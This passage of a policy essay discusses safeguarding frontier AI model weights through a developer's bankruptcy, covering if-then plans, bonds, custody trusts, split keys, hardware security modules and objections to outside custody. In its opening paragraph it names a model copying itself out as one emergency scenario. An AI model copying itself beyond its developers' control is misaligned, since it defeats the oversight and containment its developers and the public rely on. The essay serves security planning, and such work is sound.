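*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes something similar for AI emergencies. A public authority would publish a set of scenarios. Developers, cloud providers and government agencies would each file an "if-then" plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had committed. They could also post bonds or buy insurance, and would lose the money if they failed to act as promised.

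Mengesha's proposal is meant for emergencies such as cyberattacks and a model copying itself out. Extending it to bankruptcy is an inference, but it fits well. A developer could promise that, once it had less than 120 days of cash left, it would limit access to eight named people within a week, move two copies offline and delete the rest. The plan should also include the cloud provider, which could agree to keep the logs and key service running for some months after a missed payment. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests a direct line to cloud operators so that a developer can request an immediate physical shutdown.

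A bond works better than a fine against a company about to close, because the company has already handed over the money and the authority could use it to pay people to guard the weights.

The main difficulty would be getting managers to admit that the trigger had been reached. Mengesha expects companies to resist fixed triggers because they limit managers' freedom, and a failing company has a further reason to resist, because customers and lenders may leave if they find out it is in trouble. Keeping the plans confidential, as Mengesha allows, would help a little. The authority could also require regular statements from the company's bank, so that it did not depend on the managers' account.

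Money set aside in advance would solve the problem of unwilling creditors. A similar safeguard exists in nuclear regulation, where a rule reproduced by FindLaw forbids a licensee to do any decommissioning work that would leave no reasonable assurance of enough money for decommissioning. An AI developer could put the cost of several months' custody into a trust, with no right to spend it on anything else. It would have to do so while it was financially healthy, because a bankruptcy court can reverse some payments made shortly before a company files. The trust deed should also specify who may move the files. Morgan Lewis warns that it is hard to work out which AI assets belong to a bankrupt company when its own code and data are mixed with licensed components and other companies' services.

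The threat of lawsuits after a theft is a poor substitute. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds it very plausible that a sudden liability of about $20 billion would bankrupt most frontier AI start-ups, leaving their victims only partly compensated. It names Anthropic as a possible exception because Anthropic could most easily raise more money. The $1.2 million in the invented example is less than a ten-thousandth of $20 billion, so even a developer that such a liability would bankrupt could pay for the guards in advance.

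### Who could hold the weights?

The cloud provider is the easiest choice because it already has the disks and employs competent security staff, but it is probably also a creditor and may sell its own models. A specialist firm could hold the files under contract, as some already do with software source code, though few of these firms are likely to be ready for an attack by a foreign intelligence service.

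A government has the strongest defences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that governments have access to classified threat intelligence that AI developers lack. A government could also help without taking custody of the weights. Gekker and colleagues rank government background checks for private employees with sensitive access among the ten most cost-effective priorities in AI security. Their ten most important priorities include partnerships in which the state shares the cost of protection beyond what a single company could achieve. Protecting weights during a bankruptcy would suit such a partnership, although this too is an inference.

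The custodian could store the encrypted files without holding the whole key, so it couldn't run the model by itself. The key could be split into three parts, any two of which would be enough to decrypt the files, with the developer, the bankruptcy trustee and the custodian each holding one. No party could read the weights alone, and if the developer's last employee disappeared, the trustee and the custodian could still complete a sale.

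### Hardware that keeps the key

A split key protects weights only until someone reassembles it, because anyone who has the complete key can copy it. A hardware security module avoids this by keeping the key inside a tamper-resistant device and decrypting the weights there. Banks already use these modules for payments. Gekker and colleagues rank a version for model weights eighth in importance.

Such a module would partly restore the kind of accounting that works for uranium. If the only keys are in two devices that never release them, the owner can count the devices, and an inspector can see if one is missing. A thief who copied the encrypted files couldn't use them. The module could also require approval from two parties before each use, or destroy its key on a fixed date. These capabilities are inferred from how existing modules work, since no finished module for frontier models exists.

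Confidential computing, the nearest existing technology, ranks fourth in importance. It would help protect the weights if the developer's cloud provider or hosting company failed, because the developer would keep control of them. According to Gekker and colleagues, Microsoft is working on such systems with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic. However, there is no common standard for proving that chips from different makers are in secure mode, so a trustee or regulator would have trouble checking.

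Neither technology is among the ten priorities that the experts considered most cost-effective, probably because both are hard to build. Both also have to be in place early, because a module bought in the last 60 days protects only the copies made with it, and any unencrypted checkpoint from two years earlier remains as easy to steal. At SL5, RAND would go further and allow no backup method for recovering a key. This would be more secure, but the company could lose its most valuable asset if a device broke, so creditors would probably object.

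### Objections to outside custody

A government that guards a model might decide to use it for spying or weapons, and a company's financial trouble would give it an excuse to take control. This is harder if the government holds only encrypted files and one part of the key, but it can still put pressure on the other two key holders if they are in its territory. RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to secure weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power against targets at home. In such a country, a private custodian abroad might be safer. In the United States, the June 2026 withdrawal showed that officials could already force a model offline without holding a copy, so custody would give them less new power than it first appears.

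Storing several companies' weights together also creates an attractive target. Suppose five developers each hold one model and each has a 2 percent chance of having it stolen. On average, thieves get 0.1 models. If one vault holds all five and has the same 2 percent chance of being broken into, the average is still 0.1, but a single break-in would expose all five. A shared vault is therefore worthwhile only if it is clearly better guarded than the separate sites. Encrypting each model with a different key and storing the keys elsewhere would remove much of the danger, because a thief who broke in would find only encrypted files.

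Small companies may struggle with the cost. Mitch and colleagues expect government-enforced standards to give the best security of the options they compare, but also to burden industry the most. They recommend matching requirements to a company's risk and its capacity to meet them. The simplest way to do this for custody is to exempt models that are no better than free ones, as the EU Code already does. Character.ai, which built its later models on open weights, would then owe little or nothing. A small company with a frontier model should not be exempt, but it could probably afford the cost, since the $1.2 million in the example is about 1.5 percent of the reported $78 million computing bill for GPT-4.

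Mistrust between rival states is the hardest objection to answer. Barnett argues that if the United States deleted a dangerous model, it might be unable to prove this to China. He takes some hope from the START treaties, under which the United States and Russia accepted intrusive inspections despite deeply distrusting each other. But he thinks today's leaders are unlikely to accept similar inspections for AI unless they come to see them as necessary to avoid a catastrophe.

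Rival governments could still cooperate on the smaller aim of keeping weights away from criminals and terrorists, even if each suspected the other of having secret copies. Each would benefit if the other's failing companies guarded their copies. The United States paid to protect Russian uranium for the same reason, and much of that help was equipment that Russia could use without revealing where its warheads were. Secure modules for weights would be a natural equivalent, although a government would have good reason to suspect a backdoor in modules supplied by a rival.
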